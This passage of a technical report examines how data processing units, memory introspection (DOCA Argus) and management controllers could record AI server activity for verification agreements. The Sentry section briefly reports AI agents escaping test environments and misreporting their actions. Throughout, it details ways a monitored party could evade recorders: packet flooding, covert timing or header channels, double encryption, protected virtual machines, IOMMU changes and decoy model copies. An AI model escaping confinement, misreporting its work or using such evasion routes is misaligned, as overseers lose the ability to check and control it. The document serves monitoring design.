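| 256 bytes and above | Line rate | Line rate |

The original driver also reached line rate on a standard mix of packet sizes that imitates internet traffic. For comparison, Haryachyy's *Tuning a VPP Data Plane to 100GbE Line Rate* reports that one ordinary server filtered about 140 million packets per second, the full line rate for small packets. The DPU's cores are slower than a server's, but they can handle a 100-gigabit link in ordinary use.

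AI servers often use faster ports. At 400 gigabits per second, a port could carry nearly 600 million 64-byte packets per second, about seven times what the cores managed with the better driver. It would carry only about 33 million full-size packets per second, so the number of packets might not be a problem. But the cores would still have to move four times as much data as in Haryachyy's tests, which did not go above 100 gigabits per second per port.

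The tests also involved less work than recording would. With the faster driver, VPP's 12 cores spent about 300 cycles on each small packet, enough to read the headers and apply a rule. Under the assumption above, hashing one 1,500-byte packet would take about 3,000 cycles. A recorder that copies or hashes everything would therefore reach its limit at a much lower traffic rate than a filter would.

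A prover might flood the recorder with tiny packets so that it misses other traffic. The network hardware can count every packet that arrives, so the verifier could compare that count with the number of packets the recorder processed. If the recorder processed fewer, the verifier would know that the record was incomplete, but not what was missing.

### Inference traffic

Text from a language model produces little traffic by comparison. In nacicankaya's example of 32 servers and 256 GPUs, six servers process prompts and 26 generate answers. At DeepSeek's published rate of about 14,800 tokens per second per server, those 26 generate about 385,000 tokens per second in total. Most of the 250 bytes allowed for each token are labels. A sample message for the word "Hello", for example, is 228 characters long.

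385,000 × 250 bytes = 96 megabytes per second = 0.77 gigabits per second

Prompts add little traffic, less than two megabytes per second. At DeepSeek's rate of 73,700 tokens per second per server, the six prompt servers take in about 442,000 tokens per second, and each token takes roughly four bytes.

A single 100-gigabit port has about 130 times the capacity needed for all 256 GPUs' answers. If every token traveled in its own packet, 12 cores would have about 66,000 cycles per packet, while filtering took only about 300. A BlueField-3 should therefore be able to inspect this traffic in full, including decrypting it, searching the text and computing hashes. In practice, each server has its own DPU, so the work would be spread over many of them.

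This conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far too low. Actual traffic could be higher because images, video and file uploads take more space than text, and newer GPUs generate tokens faster. But even with 100 times more traffic, each server would send only about 2.4 gigabits per second. Storing full copies would then be expensive, at about 26 terabytes per server per day, so the verifier would probably store hashes instead.

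Even complete inspection can miss hidden messages. A prover could encode information in the timing of packets, in unused header fields or in the choice of words. nacicankaya roughly estimates that about 100 bits per second of hidden data might still get through a device that rewrites headers and evens out timing. Nobody has tested this figure on real traffic. At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 2,500 years, but sending in a 1,000-character instruction would take 80 seconds. Hidden messages are therefore more practical for starting undeclared work than for stealing a large model. A DPU that only copies traffic would let more hidden data through.

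### Training and storage traffic

Training is different because GPUs in different servers constantly exchange intermediate results. For the same 32 servers, nacicankaya considers using eight switches, each with 64 ports at 400 gigabits per second, to connect the group to other groups. The switches' combined capacity is 204.8 terabits per second, more than 250,000 times the inference traffic in the example. Training would not always fill these links, but copying all the traffic when they are full would take up 2.2 million terabytes a day.

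Most of this traffic also bypasses the DPU. In NVIDIA's description of Astra, the GPU network cards handle the data themselves, which is hard to reconcile with WWT's claim that every flow crossing Ethernet between racks passes through a BlueField-4. A verifier should not assume that switching a training network to Ethernet would make its contents accessible to the DPU.

nacicankaya therefore proposes putting optical splitters on every fiber between groups and recording a random selection. A sample of 0.01 percent would amount to about 20 gigabits per second, which one programmable chip could probably handle. The prover could not predict which data the verifier would get. Each captured array of numbers would be distinctive enough to compare with a partial rerun of the declared training.

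Hashes work poorly for this comparison because repeating a calculation on GPUs can give slightly different results, and any difference changes the hash completely. The recorder would probably have to keep the sampled numbers themselves, so that the verifier could accept small discrepancies. With text or stored files, the prover can keep the original instead of recalculating it.

Storage traffic falls between these two cases because it passes through the DPU in many designs but comes in bursts. nacicankaya cites DeepSeek's storage system, where traffic averages about 3 gigabytes per second and peaks at about 40. By the estimate above, a BlueField-3's cores could hash traffic at the average rate but would fall behind at less than half the peak rate. The prover could agree to limit the speed of storage transfers, or the verifier could hash the traffic on separate hardware shared by several groups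 of servers.

### What encryption hides

The inference example assumes that the DPU can read the text. Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the content of a connection between two programs. If the data stays encrypted until it reaches the host, the DPU can record addresses, times and amounts of data, but not questions or answers. Services often send one message per token, so the number and size of the messages could still give a rough count of the tokens generated.

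IPsec encrypts individual packets between two machines or sites. In tunnel mode, it wraps each packet inside another, so an observer can read only the addresses at the two ends of the tunnel, and thousands of connections look like one. An operator can use BlueField hardware to do the encryption, and software on the DPU could then inspect packets before encryption or after decryption. If the host does the encryption instead, the DPU receives only encrypted packets.

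Similarly, if the host encrypts files before writing them to storage, the DPU cannot check what they contain. It can still record that a terabyte went to storage every few hours, which would look like checkpoints. NVIDIA's DOCA Vault, which runs on the BlueField-4, checks each request to open, read or write a file, including which program made the request. NVIDIA presents Vault as access control, but a log of its decisions could also show which files a training job opened.

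Some internal traffic needs no decryption. Providers often end customers' TLS connections at a separate site closer to the customer, according to nacicankaya, so the traffic that reaches the data center may already be readable. Other operators encrypt connections between their own programs. A verifier would have to find out where each layer of encryption begins and ends.

#### Ending the encryption at the DPU

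A proxy is a program that accepts a connection on behalf of another machine and opens a second connection to pass the data on. A proxy on the DPU could decrypt a customer's request, record it, and forward it to the host if it had the private key that identifies the service to customers. For connections that the host opens, the host's software would have to accept the proxy's certificate in place of the real destination's.

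This gives the recorder readable text at once, but it also makes the DPU a more valuable target, because anyone who took control of it could read the customers' data. The host could also encrypt a message a second time before sending it, so that the proxy cannot read it. An agreement could require the proxy to block such messages, although distinguishing them from compressed files or other legitimate data would take some care.

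In earlier studies cited by Brandner, Mishra and colleagues (2026) in *Enforcing Application-Layer Policies in eBPF*, proxies between a company's internal programs increased response times by up to 185 percent and processor use by 41 to 92 percent. Their own system, Beeline, applies most of the same rules inside the operating system's kernel and cuts the typical response time by up to a factor of six. Those programs exchange very quick requests, whereas a language model takes roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds per token, so its customers would probably notice a proxy's delay less.

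#### Having the prover keep the keys

Alternatively, the DPU could record the encrypted traffic, or a hash of it, while the prover keeps the key for each session. After the session ends, the prover would give the key to a secure set of computers that checks the traffic for the verifier. The live connection would not change, and the DPU would never hold readable customer data.

This arrangement depends on the prover keeping good records. A prover with something to hide could claim to have lost a key, so an agreement would need to treat missing keys as failed checks. Some common encryption methods also let a sender craft an encrypted message that decrypts to two different texts under two different keys. The prover should therefore hand over a hash commitment to each key when the session starts, before it knows which sessions the verifier will choose.

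Storing session keys does not help if the prover never has access to them. Trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that hide data even from the machine's operator, can create session keys and erase them after use. nacicankaya concludes that neither the prover nor the manufacturer could then recover the traffic. The verifier would have to require readable traffic on the recorded links or put a proxy in the path. In April 2026, nacicankaya judged that most leading AI systems still ran on unencrypted internal networks, but expected NVIDIA's plans to make encryption more common.

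### NVIDIA Sentry and the Open Agent Safety Platform

NVIDIA now sells a product that resembles a recorder on a DPU but has a different purpose. The Open Agent Safety Platform, launched on September 28, 2026, is a design for controlling AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks. NVIDIA (2026) cites reports from several leading AI companies that agents had broken out of their test environments and that some had misreported what they did. The platform combines OpenShell, open-source software that confines agents on the host, with Sentry, which runs on a BlueField-4 DPU.

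Putting controls on separate hardware protects them if the host's software fails. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, calls Sentry a "hardware-based watchdog" and recalls a critical flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which many AI systems use. The flaw, which the security firm Wiz disclosed in 2025, let programs escape from containers, the isolated packages in which operators run them. An escaped program might be able to alter the host's logs, but it would also have to break into the DPU to change records kept there.

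#### What Sentry records and where

In the design that NVIDIA published in October, agents run on servers with NVIDIA's Vera processors, and the models they use can run elsewhere. The BlueField-4 DPU is on the agent server's only path to the model, so every request and reply has to pass through it. NVIDIA (2026) says this lets Sentry inspect the traffic without relying on agents to report their own behavior.

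DOCA Tower, a proxy that NVIDIA built on the open-source program Envoy, inspects the traffic in both directions. According to an AI-generated summary that NVIDIA published with its article, Tower decrypts TLS connections and checks each request against the operator's rules. Other AI models can classify the messages before or after they go through, to detect changes in an agent's behavior. Sentry also uses DOCA Argus, which reads the host's memory, to identify the program that made a request.

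The same summary describes "tamper-evident records" that stay on the BlueField-4 for later investigation. Operators can also connect Sentry to their existing security systems. NVIDIA's September article describes activity records that link an agent's messages to its tool use and the decisions made under the rules. Such a record would be much more informative to a verifier than a flow record, because it could include what the agent asked, which tool it used and whether the rules allowed it.

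#### Who sets the rules

The organization that runs the agents sets their rules. NVIDIA (2026) describes a gateway that manages these rules and a "policy prover", software that checks mathematically whether the rules stay within a ceiling chosen by that organization. The organization can raise an agent's ceiling, although the agent itself cannot. The policy prover is unrelated to the prover in a verification agreement.

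Sentry is therefore designed for an operator that distrusts its agents, not for a verifier that distrusts the operator. The operator could configure Tower to ignore certain requests, or run undeclared work on servers without Sentry. A verifier could ask for a fixed set of rules and a record of every change to them, but it would still need some assurance that the operator had not replaced the software. NVIDIA's control over the firmware is a separate problem.

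Sentry's position on the network also limits what it can record. A DPU on the agents' server would capture their requests to a model, but not requests that other customers might send to the same model by another route. The DPU would also not capture training on the model's GPUs. To cover all of a model's use, a verifier would need recorders at the servers that run the model, or on every route to them. The claim that the DPU is on the "only path" also depends on the cabling and on there being no other active network ports.

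#### NVIDIA's claims and outside tests

NVIDIA says BlueField-4 can enforce network and file-access rules at up to 800 gigabits per second, and that Sentry can quarantine threats within milliseconds. The 800-gigabit figure covers NVIDIA's DOCA security software as a whole. Checking an address in hardware takes much less work than decrypting and reading a message, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast DOCA Tower can read agents' requests.

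There appear to be no independent tests of Sentry or DOCA Tower. Haryachyy's results are the closest outside evidence, but they measure simple filtering on the older BlueField-3. The studies that Brandner and colleagues cite show that proxies similar to Tower can add substantial overhead, but not how Tower performs on a BlueField-4. Text traffic is light enough that Tower could well keep up with it, but it is harder to judge from the published descriptions whether its records are complete. An outside test could send a known set of requests through Tower at increasing speeds, including malformed and doubly encrypted ones, and compare its records with a separate copy of the traffic from a network tap.

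## Reading the server's memory from a data processing unit

Network records can show that a server sent a terabyte of data, but usually not which program sent it. That information is in the host's memory, where the operating system keeps lists of running programs, open files and connections. Memory introspection means reading the host's memory from another device to work out what the host is running. A DPU can do this over PCIe, the fast links between a server's processors and its cards.

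NVIDIA's tool for reading a server's memory from a DPU is DOCA Argus, which also supplies information to Sentry. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, Argus runs on a BlueField-3 or later card in DPU mode, and one card can monitor the whole server. NVIDIA built it to help operators detect break-ins and inventory their AI software, whereas a verifier would want to use it to check what the operator declares.

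### From raw memory to a list of programs

The DPU first copies parts of the host's memory using direct memory access (DMA), in which a card's hardware reads data from an address without any program on the host's processors handling the request. The copy consists of raw bytes, with no labels to show what they represent. Researchers call the difference between these bytes and useful facts about the system the semantic gap.

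Argus needs a map of the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, to interpret the numbers it reads from memory. The map shows where the kernel's main lists are and where each item is within an entry. These positions can change between kernel versions, so Argus identifies the version and uses the matching map.

The DPU can then rebuild the list of processes, or running programs. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Remote Direct Memory Introspection*, explain that Linux keeps an entry for each process, and each entry contains the address of the next. For example, the map might put the process's ID number at byte 1,000 of its entry and the next address at byte 800. The DPU reads both, goes to the next address and repeats until it returns to the first entry. If a kernel update moved the ID number to byte 1,008, a DPU with the old map would read the wrong bytes and report an incorrect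 ID number.

Each entry also contains addresses of other structures, which hold details such as the user who owns the process. The DPU can follow these addresses to link a process to its files, network connections and container.

Argus scans again after a delay that the operator sets in milliseconds, seconds or minutes. If the new list includes a process that was not in the old one, Argus can report that the process started. Rules determine which changes it reports as events (ordinary activity) and which as alerts (possible threats).

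### What Argus reports

| Subject | What Argus reports | Possible use for a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Processes | Start and end, command line, owner, processor time, hash of the program file | Which programs ran, and for how long |
| Files | Opening and closing, names and sizes, and a hash after possible changes | Which datasets a job opened and which checkpoints it wrote |
| TCP connections | Addresses, duration, bytes in each direction | Which program sent the traffic that the DPU counted |
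| Containers | Start and end, hash of the container image | Whether the prover ran the declared software package |
| Kernel modules | Loading, unloading, changed settings | Changes to the operating system itself |
| Shell commands | Commands typed in Bash, and attempts to clear or disable the history | What administrators did on the server |
| GPUs | Model, connections, operating readings | Whether the GPUs were busy |

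TCP is the protocol that most internet connections use. A container image is the package of files from which a container starts. Outside systems can identify the AI software in an image by matching the image's hash against public and private software collections.

The GPU readings could be especially useful to a verifier. By default, Argus produces one set per GPU every second, or 691,200 a day for an eight-GPU server. NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features*, the July 2026 release notes for DOCA 3.5.0, says that Argus now obtains key GPU measurements without a program on the host. NVIDIA's guide also describes figures for how much each process uses each GPU, but does not yet define the individual readings. A verifier would need to know whether the readings come from the GPU itself or from records that the host's software keeps.

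Argus can also check programs and libraries against a list of approved hashes supplied by the operator, and it raises an alert when the host runs or loads anything not on the list. Since version 3.5.0, each container can have its own list. The lists cover compiled programs, but much AI work runs from scripts. Some AI software also compiles new code while it runs, which could set off alerts during legitimate jobs.

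In version 3.1 of the guide, NVIDIA said that Argus does not violate privacy because it takes information "only from kernel structures". That claim looks too broad, since Linux normally keeps a program's command line in the program's own memory. A prover with secrets to protect would want to know exactly which memory the DPU reads.

### A training job in the record

The invented record below uses a selection of Argus's fields, in plain words, for a training job that starts at night.

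| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Activity | Process Created |
| Time | 2026-11-03, 02:14:07.318 |
| Server | node-017 |
| Container image | lab/pytorch:26.09, hash 9b41… |
| Program | /usr/bin/python3.12, hash c07a… |
| Command line | python3.12 /mnt/jobs/train.py --nodes 32 |
| Process ID | 48213 |
| User ID | 1004 |

If the prover had declared that this server only answered customers' questions, the verifier would have a good reason to ask about this job. The command line suggests that 32 servers took part, so the verifier could look for matching records on the other 31. A later record of the process ending would give the length of the run. If each of the 32 servers had eight GPUs and ran for 72 hours, the job could have used at most 32 × 8 × 72 = 18,432 GPU-hours. Multiplying that by the GPUs' top speed would give an upper limit on the number of operations.

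But the operator chose most of the text in the record. A training script can have any name, and it can ignore the instruction to use 32 servers. The program's hash identifies only the Python interpreter, which reads and runs scripts, so the hash could be the same for a script that answers customers' questions. The container image's hash doesn't cover the script either, because the script is in a shared folder outside the image. The record also leaves out the model's size and the training data, and does not show whether the GPUs did any work.

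Other records could fill some of these gaps. File events might show the job writing a large checkpoint every few hours, and GPU readings might show steady use until morning. Argus's connection records would be less helpful because NVIDIA's guide lists connection events only for TCP. GPUs in different servers usually exchange training data through remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's processors. But servers often use TCP to find one another when a job starts, so Argus might still record which machines joined the job.

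### Checking one program with App Shield

NVIDIA also had a narrower tool, the DOCA App Shield library. NVIDIA's *DOCA App Shield Agent Application Guide* describes an example program that runs on the DPU and hashes the parts of a process's memory that should never change, such as its code and libraries. The program rechecks them periodically and reports whether each check passed, stopping after the first failure. NVIDIA says the host has a small role, mainly setting up the monitoring of a new process.

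A check like this could help confirm that a declared model server kept running the same compiled code all month. It would not cover memory the program can change, which normally includes a script's instructions and the customers' data.

NVIDIA's *Customer Affecting Changes* lists DOCA 3.5.0 as the last release that supports App Shield. NVIDIA dropped it in version 3.6.0 (October 2026) and advises users to move to Argus, which it distributes as a finished service. An outside group that wanted its own memory reader would therefore have to stay on an old release or write more of the software itself.

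### How much Argus depends on the host

Argus reads memory without a helper program on the host, but the setup instructions require the host to cooperate in other ways. Version 3.1 of the guide said that Argus needs no "agents, integration, or reliance on host-based resources", and NVIDIA's software catalog entry, *DOCA Argus*, still made this claim in July 2026.

#### Access to memory

The host's input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) controls which memory each card can reach. If the IOMMU is not already in passthrough mode, NVIDIA's newest guide tells operators to switch it to that mode and restart the host. In passthrough mode, the IOMMU does not translate or restrict the memory addresses that cards use. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service*, a deployment page, also allows operators to turn the IOMMU off on servers that do not run virtual machines.

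NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) says that Argus works "without any active part from the user or the host". The document also requires the IOMMU to be enabled in the host's start-up firmware settings.

Anyone with root access to the host could change the kernel's setting, including the prover or a cloud customer who rents the whole machine and runs their own operating system. With the procedure in NVIDIA's guide, the change takes effect only after a restart, which the BMC could log. Argus's records include an ID unique to each start of the kernel, so a verifier could compare those IDs with the BMC's log. Passthrough mode also generally applies to the host's other cards, which removes a defense against a faulty or malicious one.

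#### The kernel map

Version 3.1 could usually find the files that describe the host's kernel. If it could not, an operator had to make the map by hand and redo it after kernel updates. According to NVIDIA, a 2026 release added automatic mapping from the kernel's own structures. In the newest guide, the operator makes a manual map only if automatic mapping fails, by installing debugging files on the host and running a script there.

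A missing map can stop Argus from working. Illumio, a security company whose software works with Argus, lists the lack of a suitable host profile as the cause of one start-up error.

Automatic mapping saves work, but Argus then gets the kernel's layout from the kernel it is inspecting. Argus also accepts prepared maps, so a verifier could agree on a kernel version with the prover, build the map independently and store it on the DPU. Argus could then report a mismatch if the prover installed a different kernel, and the verifier could treat that as a failed check. The prover would have to announce kernel updates in advance, which could delay urgent security fixes.

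#### Supported servers

NVIDIA noted that the first version of Argus worked only if the host used four-level paging, an older way of organizing memory addresses. Operators of some servers therefore had to change another host setting.

Version 3.1 supported only x86-64 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make. That excluded the GB200 and GB300 racks, whose Grace processors use the Arm design. NVIDIA added trial support for Grace in DOCA 3.2.0 in November 2025 and extended it in version 3.2.1. The July 2026 guide lists both processor types without labeling support for either as a trial. The Vera processors in the newest racks also use the Arm design, but the guide does not name them.

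Support for virtual machines is less clear. In the notes for version 3.2.0, NVIDIA announced support for Microsoft's and VMware's hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines on a host. But according to the newest guide, NVIDIA has tested Argus only with hypervisors based on KVM, which is part of Linux. A verifier should therefore ask for a test on the prover's setup.

The July 2026 guide claims only that Argus needs no agent on the host, which is a narrower claim than the one in version 3.1. That description is fair, but a verifier would still depend on the host's settings each time the server starts and might need a new map after each kernel update.

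### Events between scans and other gaps

Argus may miss a process that starts and ends between two scans. If the DPU scans every *T* seconds, its chance of catching a process that starts at a random moment and lasts *L* seconds, where *L* is less than *T*, is *L* ÷ *T*. With a scan every five seconds, it has a 10 percent chance of catching a half-second process. If the process runs 20 times at random moments, the chance of catching at least one run is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.

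These gaps matter little for training jobs that last for days, but more for brief actions such as copying a password or changing a setting. Some of these actions may appear afterward in the Bash records, which include a timestamped history of commands. Bash is the only shell (a program in which administrators type commands) that Argus supports.

Scanning more often would narrow the gaps but add to the DPU's workload. The host also keeps changing its memory while the DPU reads it, so a scan can combine parts of the list from slightly different moments and miss a process or include one that has already ended.

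Argus also limits how many processes, threads and open files it examines. The operator sets these limits, and Argus reports when it reaches one. A verifier should check that they are high enough for a busy AI server, which can run thousands of threads.

The DPU cannot read some data because the operating system may have moved it to disk or the IOMMU may block access to it. The host's firmware can also reserve memory that cards cannot reach. If Argus cannot identify the operating system or match it to a map, it logs an error, so the verifier can at least see that the record has a gap.

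Argus's logs can also disappear, because it stores them on the DPU and rotates them, which normally means that new files eventually replace old ones. It sends data elsewhere only if the operator turns that on. The operator can also turn off each type of event separately, so a verifier would need a record of Argus's settings.

### Research on introspection from network cards

Liu and colleagues built a system that reads memory without a DPU. It uses an ordinary network card with RDMA to fetch the host's memory and a programmable switch at the top of the rack to select the next address to read. In their tests, the system could scan memory orders of magnitude more often than tools that run in a hypervisor. It also detected rootkits (malicious programs that hide inside an operating system) without using the host's processors.

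The approach might therefore suit servers that have only ConnectX cards, including Vera Rubin racks whose buyers leave out the BlueField-4. One switch could examine several servers and would be easier to inspect than a card inside each of them.

However, Liu and colleagues assume that the host starts in a known good state and that an attacker arrives later. During this trusted start, the host gives the switch access to its memory. The assumption suits a cloud provider looking for break-ins, but a prover could start the host with a modified kernel whose lists leave out some of the work. A verifier would need separate evidence of which kernel started, such as an attestation.

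Liu and colleagues also say they were not trying to improve detection accuracy, so their results are better evidence of how fast a network card can examine memory than of how much it would miss.

*BlueGuard* (Orenbach, Ailabouni and colleagues, 2025) applies DPUs to the same problem, for both hosts and their virtual machines. It criticizes existing systems for performing poorly or for competing with virtual machines for processor time. It also says that these systems cannot examine hypervisors or machines that run without one, although Liu and colleagues had already built a system for such machines.

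Machine learning might reduce the need for exact maps. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025) uses it to recognize structures in raw memory, first in copies of memory from OpenSSH, a program for remote logins, and then in whole virtual machines. This could help when a prover uses an unfamiliar kernel, but a model's guess about a block of memory would be weaker evidence than a reading based on a map the verifier had checked.

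A verifier could measure Argus's accuracy on the cluster itself by having an inspector run a secret schedule of jobs, some lasting less than a second, and count how many appear in Argus's records. The test would show how well Argus records ordinary programs on that kernel, but not how well it records programs that an operator is trying to hide.

### Encrypted host memory

When the host uses confidential computing, its processor typically encrypts a protected virtual machine's memory with a key that it does not release, even to the machine's operator. A DPU that tried to read this memory would get encrypted data or no data.

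Argus might still be able to report that the host was running a virtual machine, because the hypervisor's memory could remain readable, but it could not list the programs inside. A prover could therefore hide a training job's command line, files and processes from the DPU by running the job in a protected virtual machine. NVIDIA's newest guide does not list protected virtual machines among the systems Argus supports.

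*RealmEye* (2026) covers introspection of Realms, the protected virtual machines in Arm's confidential computing. Any such method would presumably need help from the protected machine or the trusted software that guards it, since a card on PCIe does not have the memory encryption key.

An agreement could instead ban protected virtual machines on monitored servers. The verifier could then read the servers' memory, but customers would lose a protection they may have paid for. Alternatively, the prover could keep the protection and provide an attestation of the software that started inside the virtual machine. The verifier would then learn which software package the prover loaded, but would not get Argus's ongoing record of what that software did.

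### Access to GPU memory

Host memory contains the instructions and records of an AI job, but the model itself is mostly in GPU memory while the job runs. In *Can the DPU Arm Directly Access GPU Memory on the Same Host?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum about BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 cards, an NVIDIA employee checked with the company's engineers and replied that the DPU's Arm cores can access GPU memory. At the time, NVIDIA had no sample program and had not documented the method.

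According to NVIDIA's 2026 release notes, DOCA GPUNetIO, a toolkit for connecting GPUs to networks, can put the contents of incoming packets directly into GPU memory. Argus now also provides GPU readings. Neither function involves a DPU searching a GPU's memory while the GPU runs someone else's job, and Argus's guide describes reading only the host's memory.

Reading GPU memory from a DPU could help a verifier tell whether a model is being trained, because training constantly changes a model's weights, while a model that only answers questions normally keeps them fixed. The DPU could hash the same sample of weights every hour. Identical hashes would suggest that the model had not changed, and the verifier could compare them with a hash of the same weights in the declared model. At 50 gigabytes per second, about the speed of a 400-gigabit network port, copying all 1,440 gigabytes of GPU memory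 in a DGX B200 would take about 29 seconds, and copying a small sample would take much less time.

The DPU would first have to find the weights. AI software chooses their location, which can change each time the model loads. The GPU's driver, which runs on the host, would probably also have to make the memory available to the DPU. A prover could keep an unchanged copy of the declared model in the sampled area and train another model elsewhere on the same GPU, so the verifier would need to account for all the GPU's memory. Confidential computing on the GPU could block the readings altogether.

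## Recording power, hardware and event data on a management controller

A BMC records the server's physical state without the kernel maps and memory settings that Argus needs. Unlike Argus, it cannot list the host's running programs or open files.

### How readings reach the BMC

The BMC measures some voltages itself with an analog-to-digital converter, a circuit that turns a voltage into a number. Temperature sensors and power supplies usually send their readings over I²C, a slow two-wire connection that many chips can share.

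The BMC on a BlueField card works in a similar way. According to NVIDIA's *BMC Sensor Data*, it reads the temperature of the card's main chip and the status of its network links over a management bus called IPMB, and measures the card's supply voltages directly. NVIDIA says the IPMB sensors work only in DPU mode, so if a prover runs its cards in NIC mode, their BMCs can't report whether a network link is up.

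GPUs and network cards contain their own sensors and processors, so a BMC gets their readings by exchanging messages with them. These messages can use MCTP, a standard for management traffic between components. In April 2025, an NVIDIA engineer added code to OpenBMC that reads a GPU's temperature this way and tested it on a GB200 system. By the end of the year, OpenBMC also had sensors for a GPU's energy, power and voltage.

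NVIDIA's eight-GPU boards have a second management controller, called the HMC. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* describes checking whether the HMC is running by sending a request to the server's BMC, which suggests that the BMC relays the HMC's replies. A GPU power reading may therefore pass through the GPU's firmware, the HMC and the BMC before it reaches a verifier, and altered software at any of these points could change it. NVIDIA also warns that resetting the BMC may reset the HMC, which briefly delays readings from the GPU board.

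Each compute tray, NVLink switch tray and power shelf in a GB300 rack has its own controller, so a verifier would have to collect readings from at least 35 controllers, not counting those on the BlueField cards.

### IPMI and Redfish

Administrators communicate with BMCs mainly through two standards. The Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI) dates from 1998 and uses compact binary messages. Its successor, Redfish, uses ordinary web technology and returns labeled values as text. Many BMCs support both, although IPMI has known security weaknesses.

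An observer can request each reading from a BMC (polling) or subscribe to telemetry that the BMC streams without further requests. The *Redfish Telemetry White Paper* (2022) from DMTF, the industry group that maintains Redfish, covers both methods. An administrator defines a report, such as the power draw of all eight GPUs every second. The BMC then keeps the latest report for observers to collect, sends each report to subscribers, or does both.

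Redfish also has fields for a reading's estimated error, the time between updates and the accuracy of the timestamps. A verifier would want all three, but manufacturers can leave them out.

An administrator can switch off the telemetry service, which stops the BMC from updating its reports. An observer who keeps polling might then receive the same old report each time. A fault can have a similar effect. NVIDIA warns that power and sensor readings on the DGX B300 can freeze until someone resets the BMC. Because a frozen reading resembles a steady load, a verifier should treat a long run of identical power values as missing data.

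### Readings available on a current GPU server

The manual for NVIDIA's Mission Control software lists several hundred Redfish readings for the DGX GB200, though the list can change with the hardware and firmware. The table combines readings from this list with the inventory and log functions that BMCs commonly provide.

| Subject | Readings | Possible use for a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Each GPU, host processor and power supply, and the GPUs' total | When the GPUs were working hard |
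| Energy | Running totals for each GPU and power supply | Total consumption between two dates |
| Temperature | GPUs, memory, drives, network cards, cooling air | A second indication of load |
| GPU activity | Use of GPU memory and of circuits for different kinds of arithmetic | What kind of calculation ran |
| Data movement | Traffic over NVLink and PCIe | Whether GPUs exchanged data |
| Inventory | Models, serial numbers, firmware versions | Whether someone swapped a part or updated its software |
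| Restarts | Last reset of the GPU board, resets of each GPU | Possible gaps in the record |
| Chassis | Intrusion sensor | Whether someone opened the case |
| Errors | Memory, PCIe and NVLink faults | Failing or disconnected parts |
| Access | Logins to the BMC and other security events | Who could have changed its settings |

The NVLink readings could be especially useful because that traffic bypasses the DPU. They show how much data each GPU sent and received over NVLink, but not what the data contained.

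The inventory can include the names and firmware versions of individual components, as in an example from NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* for the DGX B200. A verifier could save this list at the start of an agreement and later check for changes. At least some server models would need to be on when the list is made. Dell's *PowerEdge* explains that Dell's BMC does not list the H100 GPU board while the server is off.

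Event names vary between manufacturers. CryptoLabs' *IPMI Monitor*, a third-party guide, lists NVIDIA's own event types for the older DGX A100, including security audits, chassis intrusion, firmware changes and starts. A verifier would need the manufacturer's definitions to interpret these events. NVIDIA's *Collateral References* lists a telemetry catalog for its data-center products, but gives only a document number in NVOnline, the company's partner portal.

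Redfish can also change how a server runs. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* describes power-management software that uses Redfish to set limits for GPUs, processors and memory. A prover would therefore probably want to give the verifier a read-only account, and the verifier would want a record of every change the prover's administrators make.

### Update rates and accuracy

According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), NVIDIA's GPUs produce about 10 new power values per second. Until a driver update in May 2023, software could usually obtain only averages, which smooth out short changes.

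NVIDIA's *nsmd*, a program that gathers GPU readings for a BMC, polls priority sensors every 150 milliseconds and GPU performance readings every second. It reads the other sensors in rotation as time allows. gBMC's *gb200nvl gpu chassis*, a configuration file for GB200 systems, marks GPU temperature as a priority sensor. *nsmd* also counts errors and timeouts, which could help a verifier find gaps in the readings.

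An outside observer may get data less often, which can cause aliasing, an error that comes from sampling a changing quantity too rarely. For example, if a GPU alternates between 1,000 watts and 400 watts every half second, its average is 700 watts, but a sensor that takes one instantaneous sample per second could record 1,000 watts every time.

Training can produce this kind of pattern, because thousands of GPUs calculate together and then wait for one another's results. An energy counter, which adds up consumption continuously, is less vulnerable to the problem. The GB200 list includes such counters, though a verifier would still need to know how often each counter's circuit takes a measurement.

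*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports unusually detailed measurements from a Meta cluster of about 83,000 GB200 GPUs. A metering chip in each rack's power supply produces a reading every 100 milliseconds. Another chip averages the readings over one second, and Meta's monitoring system logs the result every few seconds.

Ardestani and colleagues found that these readings were consistently too high when compared with an oscilloscope on a rack's input and with sensors on the electrical panels that feed several racks. They suspect that the power supplies overstate consumption partly by design, to avoid overloading the electrical system. The 70th percentile of each minute's readings (the value that 70 percent of them fall below) matched the panel sensors best. A correction like this can make the readings useful, but a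 verifier would have to derive it separately for each type of power supply.

GPU sensors can also have large errors. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) cites an older comparison in which energy figures from a GPU's sensor differed from those of an external meter by up to 73 percent.

Dedicated meters perform much better. *DiG* (2018) describes an out-of-band system that samples 50,000 times a second at the server's plug, with an error below 1 percent. The Green500 ranks supercomputers by energy efficiency and has several levels of measurement quality. Level 3 requires 5,000 samples a second for the whole system, according to *Green500* (2026), an account of qualifying a cluster for the ranking.

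| Source of readings | Update rate | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPU power sensor | About 10 a second | Up to 73% error in one older comparison |
| *nsmd* on a BMC | Priority sensors about 7 times a second, performance readings once a second | Depends on the sensor |
| Meta's rack power supplies | Logged every few seconds | Consistently too high |
| *DiG* meter | 50,000 samples a second | Error below 1% |

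A verifier who only wants to know whether a server was busy overnight could use any of these meters. The faster and more accurate ones matter more for estimating how much computation took place, including by cross-checking energy use against an outside meter.

### A year of readings from Summit

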